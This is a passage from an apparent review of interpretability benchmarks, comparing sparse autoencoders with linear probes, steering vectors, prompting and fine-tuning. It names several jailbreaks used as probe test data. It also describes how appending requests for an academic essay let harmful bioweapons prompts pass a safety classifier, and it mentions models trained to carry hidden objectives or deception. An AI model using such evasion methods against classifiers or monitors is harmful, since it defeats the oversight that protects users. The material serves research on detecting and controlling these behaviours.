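| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Method A has an area of 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.5 = 0.90, and method B has 0.015 + 0.24 + 0.475 = 0.73. At half size the two look nearly equal, so a researcher who favoured method B could have reported only that size. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out parts of the model that hurt performance, so MIB has a second measure that penalises any distance from 1.

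The second track tests whether a method can find causal variables, which are intermediate results that a model might compute. For instance, a person carries a 1 when adding 37 and 48, but not when adding 32 and 41. A method has to locate this variable in the model's activations and separate it from everything else there. Researchers then copy the variable's value from the first sum into the second. If the method has found the carry, the model should answer 83 instead of 73. Unlike faithfulness, this test has a right answer for every swap, although researchers are still only hypothesizing that the model uses the variable at all.

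On circuits, the best methods were those that estimate each connection's importance from gradients and those that train a mask. On causal variables, distributed alignment search did best. It uses examples with known answers to learn a rotation of the activation space in which swapping some of the coordinates has the expected effect. SAE latents did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. Their loss to distributed alignment search is understandable, since that method had seen labelled examples of the variable, but neurons require no extra training, while an SAE takes a lot of compute to train. Mueller and colleagues took the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field.

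*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on an open contest that used the benchmark, held with a workshop on analysing language models. In the circuit track, entrants did well by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose effects were unstable. In the other track, they made substantial gains by replacing the rotation with non-linear maps. This second result needs some caution, because a more flexible map can fit a variable that the model doesn't use in that form. A control with random weights would help to show how much of the gain comes from the model.

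### Small puzzles and a harder score

Some researchers have continued to use networks far smaller than those in MIB. In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series that was still running in 2026, participants reverse-engineer toy networks trained on tasks such as counting the distinct symbols in a list of ten. As in Casper's challenges, they know the task and have to work out how the network does it.

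The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Greenblatt had said might have a real plan, proposes a way to score explanations in this situation. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has fully explained. ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of a network's loss derived from its mechanism. The baseline is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results.

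Suppose the loss is the share of wrong answers, and a network gets 10% wrong. With n random inputs, the mean squared error of the sampled estimate is

0.1 × 0.9 / n

so 900 inputs give 0.0001, or a typical error of one percentage point. An explanation beats sampling if it gets at least as close with less compute. Anyone can find the true loss to high accuracy by sampling for long enough, so this test has a right answer even though nobody knows the mechanism. It is also hard to pass with a persuasive story. But for now it applies to networks of a size that has no practical use, and like any average it can hide rare misbehaviour.

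### Planted faults and natural ones

These tests would matter less if planted faults were unlike the ones engineers need to find. Casper and colleagues accept in their 2023 paper that trojans may be much easier to find than those faults, because planting one tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the output. They call the benchmark one source of evidence among several. The competition report defends the use of trojans as a "basic sanity check".

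The natural-feature trojans partly answer this objection. They worked less than half the time, and Casper and colleagues compare the link between forks and cicadas to the links that any ImageNet network learns between forks and food. Weak trojans were also not obviously harder to find. The two weakest of the four secret trojans received the most correct guesses, though four is far too few to show a pattern.

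Casper and colleagues also looked for natural faults. They used SNAFUE on a network without planted trojans, pasting in small natural images to make the network confuse each class with similar ones. SNAFUE found faults that people could easily describe. For example, a picture of a cat could make the network call a photocopier a printer. Of 50,000 pasted images, 6.9% fooled the network at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of pieces cut from photographs of the target class itself. Between unrelated classes, such as clothing and traffic, only one natural image in 1,000 did. So a method that did well on planted faults could also find some natural ones, but nobody knows how many it missed.

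*InterpBench* argues that if a method can't find the circuit in its networks, which are tiny and run only one program each, it won't give faithful results on a large language model. On this view, failing the test counts heavily against a method, though passing it proves little. That is reasonable if the artificial networks are easier in every respect, but they might be strange in ways that make a method suited to natural networks fail. Casper and colleagues are more cautious about their own benchmark, and say it isn't clear how strongly failure should count against a tool. With the style trojans, for example, the people taking the survey may have failed rather than the tools. Researchers have since planted subtler flaws by training language models to pursue hidden objectives. This brings the test closer to what alignment researchers worry about but makes it harder to say exactly what has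 been planted.

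## Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Labelled text lets researchers check interpretability methods against known answers in an ordinary language model, without planting anything in it. Linear probes already use these labels with little compute, so they are an established baseline for SAEs to beat.

There was reason to expect that they might. In a mid-sized model, a linear probe has thousands of weights, which it can use to pick up accidental patterns. If a dataset's harmful requests are all commands, while many of the harmless ones are questions, a probe might learn to treat a question mark as evidence that a request is harmless, and then miss a harmful question. A probe limited to a few SAE latents, with labels like "weapons" or "threats", has less opportunity to do this. It might do slightly worse on familiar data, because an SAE leaves out part of the activation, but it ought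 to transfer better to new data.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose to test probing partly for this reason. They wanted an objectively measurable task that people outside interpretability cared about and where SAEs might have an edge.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

The first results were mildly encouraging for SAEs. In October 2024, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, some on the model's raw activations and others on SAE latents. The classifiers trained on latents did about as well as the others or slightly better on most of the synthetic test data, and slightly worse on a dataset called "human".

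The latents had their clearest advantage on prompts that the researchers had translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or into encodings such as base64, which turns text into letters and digits. On these prompts, classifiers using the latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for those using the raw activations. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

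To reach 0.96, Bricken and colleagues trained the SAE on data that were 90% biology and used max-pooling, taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt instead of its value at the last token. They asked readers to treat the work like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting, and said that raw activations might be the better choice when performance matters most.

### A test on 113 datasets

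Kantamneni and colleagues tried the idea on a much larger scale, collecting 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a piece of text. Some questions are easy, such as whether an athlete plays basketball. Others are hard even for people, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. Most of the experiments used activations from layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B.

To build an SAE probe, they ran the training examples through the model and passed the last token's activations through an SAE. They then computed, for each latent i,

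|average of fᵢ on "yes" examples − average of fᵢ on "no" examples|

and kept the latents with the largest differences, usually 16 or 128 of them. Finally, they trained a linear classifier on these latents alone. The baselines used the raw activations. They were logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), the same after compressing the activations to a few dimensions, a method that copies the labels of the most similar training examples, boosted decision trees, and a small neural network.

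Trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test score makes SAEs look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by imitating a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. The practitioner compares all the methods on validation data (examples held back from training) and uses the one that does best. In this approach, which they called the "quiver of arrows", they tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improves the practitioner's test score.

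For example, suppose logistic regression is the best baseline, with an AUC of 0.92 on the validation data and 0.91 on the test data, while an SAE probe gets 0.93 and 0.90. A practitioner choosing by validation AUC would pick the SAE probe if it were available, and would get a test AUC of 0.90 instead of 0.91.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average score fell slightly |
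| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | From 5% to 95% of examples were "yes" | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight datasets with altered test examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so one SAE probe had to be compared directly with logistic regression. The main experiments, except the one on shifted data, were repeated on Llama-3.1-8B and gave much the same result.

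Two choices may have favoured the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, though a few latents at another layer might have made a concept easier to find. They also added several SAE probes at once, which gave the practitioner more chances to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck. They acknowledge the second problem and report that the best SAE probe still did worse than the baselines when they compared test scores directly.

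The results on shifted data are the most damaging, because a few meaningful latents should have helped with transfer. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and for the shifted version the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The best latent was labeled "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". Its AUC was 0.99 in English and only 0.64 in French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active in English and did not fire on the French at all. It mostly responds to the English words rather than the concept its label describes.

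Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant latents caused the losses on shifted data. They took the eight latents with the largest differences and had OpenAI's o1 model rank them by the relevance of their descriptions. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, but did not help with a third. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. On the living-room task, o1 reasonably ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, but that latent had the highest AUC of the eight in French.

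### A stronger baseline

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know why Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes when they had not. Their own SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. When they adopted max-pooling and tested it on 60 randomly chosen datasets, the share rose to 19.6%, which looked like a real gain.

But the baseline still read only the last token. Anthropic had given its baseline the same max-pooling, by taking the highest value of each raw activation across the prompt. This works poorly, because a single entry in an activation usually has no meaning of its own, so its highest value has none either. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe that learns which tokens to read. It has two vectors, q and v, and computes

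Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The vector v detects the concept, as in an ordinary probe, and q determines each token's weight. When this baseline was included and both methods could use either last-token or pooled versions, SAE probes performed best on 8.7% of datasets.

This explains how Anthropic's advantage on ordinary test data could have come from a weak baseline. It doesn't explain the gap between 0.96 and 0.90 on translated and encoded prompts, because the comparison on 60 datasets did not use shifted data. Anthropic's SAE had also been trained on far more text about the relevant subject. That result therefore remains a possible exception, though it comes from one preliminary experiment on one topic.

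*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an online summary, describes the researchers' results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. They also tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Later designs reconstruct activations better for the same number of active latents, but any improvement in probing was too small to distinguish from noise. Reducing reconstruction error, which researchers have worked on for years, may have been the wrong goal if the aim is a useful tool.

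### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a more in-depth study of a single task, detecting requests for harmful help. These included requests containing a jailbreak, which is wording meant to trick a model into doing something it would normally refuse. A request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked. The study used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20.

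The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. Smith and colleagues added four jailbreaks to harmful requests: "AIM", a role-play, a "cocky genius" persona, and a string of odd characters found by an algorithm. They also made some requests harmless while keeping their alarming text, for instance by asking only how many words it contained.

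The 3,850 OOD examples came from different collections and used two other jailbreaks, "evil confidant" and one by Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker. They also included new harmless disguises, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals. A probe that had only learned to recognise the training jailbreaks, or alarming words, should have performed poorly on these examples.

| What the probe used | Familiar data | OOD data |
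|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of about 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit even the training data | Worse than raw activations, though the best fine-tuned latent sometimes came close |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than raw activations |
| SAE reconstruction | AUC lower by 0.002 | AUC lower by 0.048 |
| Reconstruction after fine-tuning on chat | AUC lower by 0.002 | AUC lower by 0.039 |

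Smith and colleagues had expected an SAE probe to do worse than a linear probe on in-distribution data, since labels guide a linear probe directly to the concept. They were surprised that the SAE probe also did worse on out-of-distribution data, and that the linear probe did so well. They had predicted that the linear probe's many weights would pick up accidental patterns, but this hardly happened.

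The researchers worried that the SAEs were at a disadvantage because their training data contained no replies from the chat model. So they trained new SAEs on chats and fine-tuned existing ones. Both helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap between the sparse probes and the ordinary probe.

The ordinary probe scored 0.999, so the SAEs could at best have matched it. Smith and colleagues would have accepted a near tie as a good sign if the SAE probe worked in a different way. Still, a task on which the ordinary probe made more mistakes would have given SAEs a better chance to show an advantage.

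### What the reconstructions leave out

An SAE probe could fail simply because it uses too few latents. The reconstruction experiment tests this by training an ordinary probe on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of the activation x, with no limit on the number of latents. Any drop in performance compared with a probe on x must then come from what the SAE leaves out or distorts.

A loss of 0.048 means that the probe puts about 49 pairs in 1,000 in the wrong order, instead of about one. On familiar data the loss was negligible, so a test on that data alone would have suggested that the SAE kept almost everything important. The reconstruction evidently keeps enough information to separate the training examples, but not all of the information that lets the ordinary probe handle new jailbreaks.

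Anthropic had seen another sign of this when Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on the residual alone, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or the raw activations. They suggested that the sparsity penalty makes latents fire too weakly, which leaves a trace of every concept in the residual. They did not investigate further, but adding the residual to the latents closed the gap where the latents had done worse.

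Smith and colleagues could not say exactly why their SAE probes transferred badly. They listed several possible reasons:

- "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help.
- The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly.
- It may be missing some of them altogether.
- It may represent accidental patterns just as cleanly as meaningful ones, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the meaningful ones.

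Later work makes it more plausible that SAEs miss concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from known directions. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those directions, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well even when most of its dictionary is wrong.

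*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) offers another explanation, which also applies to linear probes. A model may have to recognise a combination of concepts that never occurred together in the probe's training data. This is hard when the model's activations represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

The smallest case has three concepts in a flat plane, with directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ at 120° to one another, so that d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0. Suppose that every text contains two of the concepts, and that someone trains a probe to detect the first one using only two combinations:

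| Concepts in the text | Activation | Contains concept 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | d₁ + d₂ = −d₃ | Yes |
| 2 and 3 (training) | d₂ + d₃ = −d₁ | No |
| 1 and 3 (test) | d₁ + d₃ = −d₂ | Yes |

The natural boundary runs halfway between −d₃ and −d₁. But −d₂ is equally far from both, so the new combination falls exactly on the boundary and the probe can do no better than chance. A method given the three directions could do better by searching for the smallest set of positive amounts that add up to −d₂, which is one unit each of d₁ and d₃.

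This kind of search is called sparse coding, and an SAE's encoder replaces it with a single quick calculation. In synthetic experiments in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, sparse coding recovered the concepts where SAEs failed. The paper proposes this failure as one reason for the poor results on shifted data in Kantamneni and colleagues' study. Nobody can test that explanation directly on a language model, because the model's true concepts are unknown. Linear probes share the weakness, so it doesn't explain why they did better than SAEs.

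### Finding faults in a dataset

All three groups found SAEs useful for something other than classification. When Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless requests, one seemed to detect question marks. They noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions. Another accidental difference was that some examples ended in brackets. They cleaned up the formatting before running their main experiments, and doubted that they would have noticed the problem if they had used only linear probes.

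This complicates their comparison, because the SAEs helped to remove patterns that would probably have misled the linear probe that outperformed them. Someone who used linear probes without looking at an SAE might have got a worse probe.

At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for the formatting of academic assignments, which their classifier treated as a sign that a prompt was harmless. To test this, they took 300 harmful prompts that the classifiers had flagged and appended requests for things like a 2,000-word essay with quotations from research. Almost all the prompts then passed as harmless, even with the classifier that used raw activations. As a baseline, they looked for texts that activated the most influential entries of the raw activations, and found phrases like "Thanks so much for your help!", which had far less effect when appended. In this case, the latents led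 researchers to a weakness in a classifier that didn't use an SAE, which a simpler search had missed.

Kantamneni and colleagues had less reason to credit SAEs. In a dataset of human-written and AI-written texts, they found a latent that fired mainly on full stops and separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. But they could have learned this from an ordinary probe. When they ran one over 2.8 million tokens of general text, its highest scores were mostly on punctuation. They concede that this baseline shows only the most important pattern a probe has learned, while an SAE can separate several. The SAE was also convenient because other people had already built websites for browsing latents.

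Their other example concerns CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, but its output often didn't match the labels. One sentence labelled grammatical was "An example of these substances be tobacco." The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority judgment differed from 25% of the labels. People had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check, so the models may have been too strict.

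Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences. Across all the sentences, it agreed with the language models about as often as the latent did. The latent did considerably better on the disputed sentences, presumably because a probe trained on faulty labels partly learns their errors. The latent must therefore have done worse on the undisputed sentences. The latent is useful for checking a dataset's labels, but it is not a better classifier overall.

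### Reading a probe's score

A high score can also come from accidental patterns in a dataset. On three of Kantamneni and colleagues' news-topic datasets, a single latent had an AUC of about 0.99, apparently because it responded to text length. A probe could score almost perfectly on these datasets without using any information about the topic.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score between two reference points. The floor is the score of a classifier that sees only some simple description of the input, such as word counts. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input. The useful quantity is

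(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

which is the share of the available room that the probe fills.

Garg applied this to four well-known probing studies. One studied a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, where a linear probe could tell with 74% accuracy whether a square was black, white or empty. Chance was 46%, so this looks respectable. But a classifier that knows only who placed each disc, and ignores the rule that discs change colour, gets 80%. The board follows entirely from the moves, so the ceiling is 100% and the probe's share is

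(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

Later researchers instead used a linear probe to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, and it reached 99% accuracy. That closed 92% of the gap between a similar baseline and perfect accuracy. The network does represent the board, but in terms of "mine" and "theirs".

The other studies had mixed results. Probes for whether a statement is true looked unimpressive on statements about which of two numbers is larger, because Garg's text classifier scored 97–99% from the wording alone. But when trained on those statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, the classifier did no better than chance, while the published probes reached 97%. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social class scored 94–98%, but a classifier that counted words and short phrases in the conversations scored 92–98%. The conversations came from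 role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' scores don't show whether the model represents them.

A probe's score can also fall on new data because the data contain less information. Garg trained small networks on a statistical task where he could calculate the floor and ceiling for a probe's score exactly. After a shift in the data, one probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's share of the range between floor and ceiling therefore rose from 0.78 to 0.82, and the network's representation was as good as before.

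Two probes tested on the same data share a floor and a ceiling, so these reference points don't change which probe is better, but they do affect how impressive the better score is. A word-counting classifier trained on the DeepMind requests would show how much of the 0.999 depended on the model's activations. The harmless requests that contained alarming text should have made word counting difficult, so the floor may well be low. Garg recommends choosing the reference points before looking at the probe's score, because a different floor can lead to a different conclusion.

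### The decision to deprioritise SAEs

Smith and colleagues announced alongside their results that the DeepMind team was deprioritising fundamental research on SAEs for the time being. They called the probing results disheartening but said those alone would not have made them change direction. Other groups had reported SAE failures at steering and unlearning, and Apollo Research had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

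They gave more weight to the shortage of successes than to failure on any one task, which might have been badly suited to SAEs. If SAEs were a big step forward, they thought, it should not have been so hard to find a convincing case where SAEs beat the baselines. Most of the clear successes came from narrow or contrived settings. They suspected that the field had put too much effort into SAEs, hoping SAEs would transform everything else it wanted to do.

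Smith and colleagues still planned to use SAEs as one tool among others, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour, and did not think everyone should stop working on them. They could imagine returning to SAE research if someone made progress on the main problems. They wanted future work to study why SAEs fail on downstream tasks and to spend less effort on reconstruction scores. They also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with less compute, since a practical tool may not need a perfect dictionary. The team itself turned to comparing versions of a model and studying models with planted deceptive behaviour, among other subjects.

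They recommended using linear probes more in practice. The probes had detected harmful intent almost perfectly and cost little to run, so Smith and colleagues thought companies could already use them to monitor their most advanced models. Theory may explain why such a simple method works. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that parts of a transformer pass information to one another through linear operations, which forces the model to keep that information in consistent directions.

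### Detection and discovery

Sam Marks, who had led the gender bias study that Casper praised, thought these experiments did not test the main claims about SAEs. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, he wrote that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few latents might transfer no better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers transfer better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He had never seen a strong reason to expect this, though he was glad someone had checked.

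A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. A narrow loss would have been acceptable, but a clear gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

Marks also objected to treating the result as a contest between two interpretability methods, because someone who uses a linear probe only as a classifier, and never examines its direction, has not interpreted anything. Although he had started by defending SAEs from the negative results, he therefore thought that a win for linear probes should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole, not just in SAEs.

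He suggested a fairer test, in which people read the labels of the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues' experiment with o1 was a small version of this, with the model reading the labels instead of people, and it brought only modest gains. Marks was more interested in cases where nobody can collect data that separate the right concept from a misleading one. His example was his own study of gender bias, but deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but still expected the approach to help where no such shortcut exists. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common, because researchers could put the effort into collecting better data instead.

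Peng and colleagues argue for using SAEs for discovery by separating tasks that start with a known concept from tasks that look for an unknown one. Building a probe or steering a model requires choosing a concept first, whereas asking what distinguishes two sets of texts yields a concept as the answer. They see SAEs' recent successes in tasks that look for unknown concepts, and they suggest using SAEs to find unexpected causes of bias in a model or unknown factors that predict people's health.

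The distinction fits the evidence from probing well. SAEs mostly lost when researchers supplied the concept, and helped most when they revealed patterns nobody had thought to look for, such as question marks or academic formatting. But discovery needs baselines as much as detection does. Several people discussing the DeepMind results, including Marks, had come to see SAEs as something like a clustering method, which sorts data into groups that may not match the model's own concepts. One of them pointed out that it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's activations and no expensive training. Anthropic's experiment with the academic formatting used a weak baseline, the individual entries in an activation, which rarely mean much. A stronger baseline would have been to give a language model the same prompts and ask what the harmless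 ones had in common.

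## Steering and unlearning against simpler methods

Steering and unlearning change a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. A steering or unlearning method can therefore fail by leaving the behaviour unchanged or by making the model worse at other tasks.

### Anger and weddings

In *Activation Steering with SAEs* (2024), Conmy and Nanda measured both kinds of failure in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. They steered the model, sampled many continuations of a prompt, and counted how many contained words from a target list, such as words about weddings. To measure the damage, they recorded the steered model's average error in predicting ordinary text.

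Both numbers depend on the steering strength. Stronger steering produces more wedding words, up to a point, but also more errors. Suppose one vector succeeds in 60% of continuations with an error of 3.2, and another in 70% with an error of 3.9. The second steers more, but at a higher strength the first might also reach 70%, with an error below 3.9. Conmy and Nanda therefore tried each vector at many strengths and compared the resulting curves.

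Conmy and Nanda's baselines were steering vectors from earlier researchers. The anger vector was the activation on "Anger" minus the activation on "Calm". The earlier researchers had added it to sentences beginning "I think you're". Conmy and Nanda ran "Anger" through an SAE and found that the most active latent clearly represented anger, though it made up only 16% of the total latent activation. Adding this one latent's direction gave a better trade-off than adding the whole vector. The word list was a crude measure, since it counted a continuation that began "you're a fool" as a failure.

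Results were worse for the wedding vector, which originally came from subtracting "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly". When Conmy and Nanda kept only the latents that looked relevant, the vector got notably worse. Some latents from the subtracted sentence mattered a lot, and they weren't sure why. They did improve the original vector by removing two directions for blank spaces, which came only from padding the sentences to equal length.

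The anger result was one of the first signs that SAEs could help control a language model, but it covers a single concept with an unusually obvious latent. Conmy and Nanda also compared SAEs only with other steering vectors, and did not try prompting or fine-tuning.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the comparison much broader. They tested two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were labels of SAE latents from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing them, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 training responses that contained it, and the model being tested wrote 72 that did not.

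In the detection task, a method has to detect whether a passage contains a given concept. Some test passages use a related word in a different sense. For the concept of river banks, for example, a passage might mention a bank that lends money.

In the steering task, the model answers general instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. Wu and colleagues used ten instructions per concept and 14 steering strengths. They chose the best strength on five of the instructions and scored the method on the other five. A language model acted as judge, giving each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

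score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. Suppose the instruction asks for a pancake recipe and the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge:

| Response | c | i | f | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good recipe with no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| A fluent essay on the bridge with no recipe | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| A good recipe that mentions the bridge awkwardly | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
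| A clumsy, partial recipe with some bridge in it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With an ordinary mean, a method that did nothing could score 1.33 and beat one that was mediocre in all three respects. The harmonic mean is zero for any response that fails completely in one of them.

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. The fine-tuning baselines included full fine-tuning, LoRA, and LoReFT, which trains small edits to the activations. Difference in means is the familiar way of making a steering vector by subtracting average activations. Wu and colleagues also entered a method of their own, ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector to both detect and steer. The averages over both models were:

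| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) | Win rate against the SAE at steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning (small model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
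| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – | – |

Prompting's lead over LoReFT comes from the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07 and LoReFT about 0.77. On the smaller model, they scored almost the same. The SAE scored far below both prompting and LoReFT. It also scored below difference in means on average, but did better on about two concepts in five.

The detection scores look less impressive next to the word-counting classifier, which scored 0.914. With that score as Garg's floor and a perfect score as the ceiling, the best method, at 0.942, covers only about a third of the range between them ((0.942 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914)). The ordinary SAE scored well below the floor. Passages written by a language model evidently contain verbal patterns that reveal the concept.

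Methods that detected a concept well did not necessarily steer towards it well. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the SAE latent that best detected each concept, instead of relying on the latent's label, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but its steering score fell slightly.

SAEs had some disadvantages in this comparison. Most of the other methods got 144 labelled examples per concept, while the ordinary SAE got none. For the smaller model, the researchers had to use SAEs trained on the version without chat training. They also accept that the labels partly explain the SAEs' results, because automatic labelling tends to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench for building its whole concept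 list from such labels, which are often very fine-grained. But people steering with an SAE would normally choose a latent by its label, so bad labels are a problem for them too.

### Choosing better latents

The detection results suggest that the SAEs did poorly partly because a latent can respond reliably to a concept in the text without much affecting what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes "input features", which track what the model reads, from "output features", which influence what it writes next. One latent in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B fired on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, amplifying a latent for hair in a later layer led the model to write a sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

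To find output features, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience," and increase one latent's activation. They then check whether the words that the latent's dictionary direction should favour become more likely to come next. This takes one run of the model per latent and needs no labelled data. Latents with high output scores were mostly in later layers, and few of them also had high input scores.

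They then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B and discarded latents with low output scores:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, from AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

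Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but at layer 31, three quarters of the gain was present before they did any filtering. They suggest this could be because they drew different instructions from the same datasets or because the judge's ratings are unstable. Either explanation makes it risky to compare the new scores with AxBench's old ones.

The filter also limits the SAE's average to concepts whose latents passed, while the other methods' scores cover all 500. The concepts left after filtering may be easier for every method. The output score doesn't help someone whose concept belongs to a latent that fails, but it does seem to identify latents worth steering with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for producing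 it.

In a later reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) addressed the labels using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag questions with topics like "baseball". They matched each tag to latents that fired often on posts with that tag, and also applied a loose version of Arad and colleagues' filter. On several forums, the selected latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting was still better.

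This comparison has a similar weakness, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, many of which are more complex than "baseball". Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones. Jørgensen and Hansen considered whether simpler labels made the judge's job easier, but thought this couldn't explain everything, since the SAE had nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating. They also found responses that plainly matched a label but got a concept score of 0. Their method needs a labelled dataset, so it loses some of the advantage of training an SAE without labels.

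### Training better vectors

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu et al., 2025) introduces RePS, a better way to train steering vectors, without SAEs. The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, one ordinary and one containing the target concept. Earlier methods trained the vector to make the answer with the concept likely. RePS trains it to make that answer more likely than the ordinary one, and to reverse that preference when the vector's direction is removed from the activations.

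| | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Single vector with RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA with RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

The two largest models belong to the newer Gemma 3 family, and their tests used only 100 concepts and allowed longer answers. RePS can beat prompting on the 2B model but trails it on every larger one. This is consistent with bigger models being better at following instructions.

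### What prompts can't do

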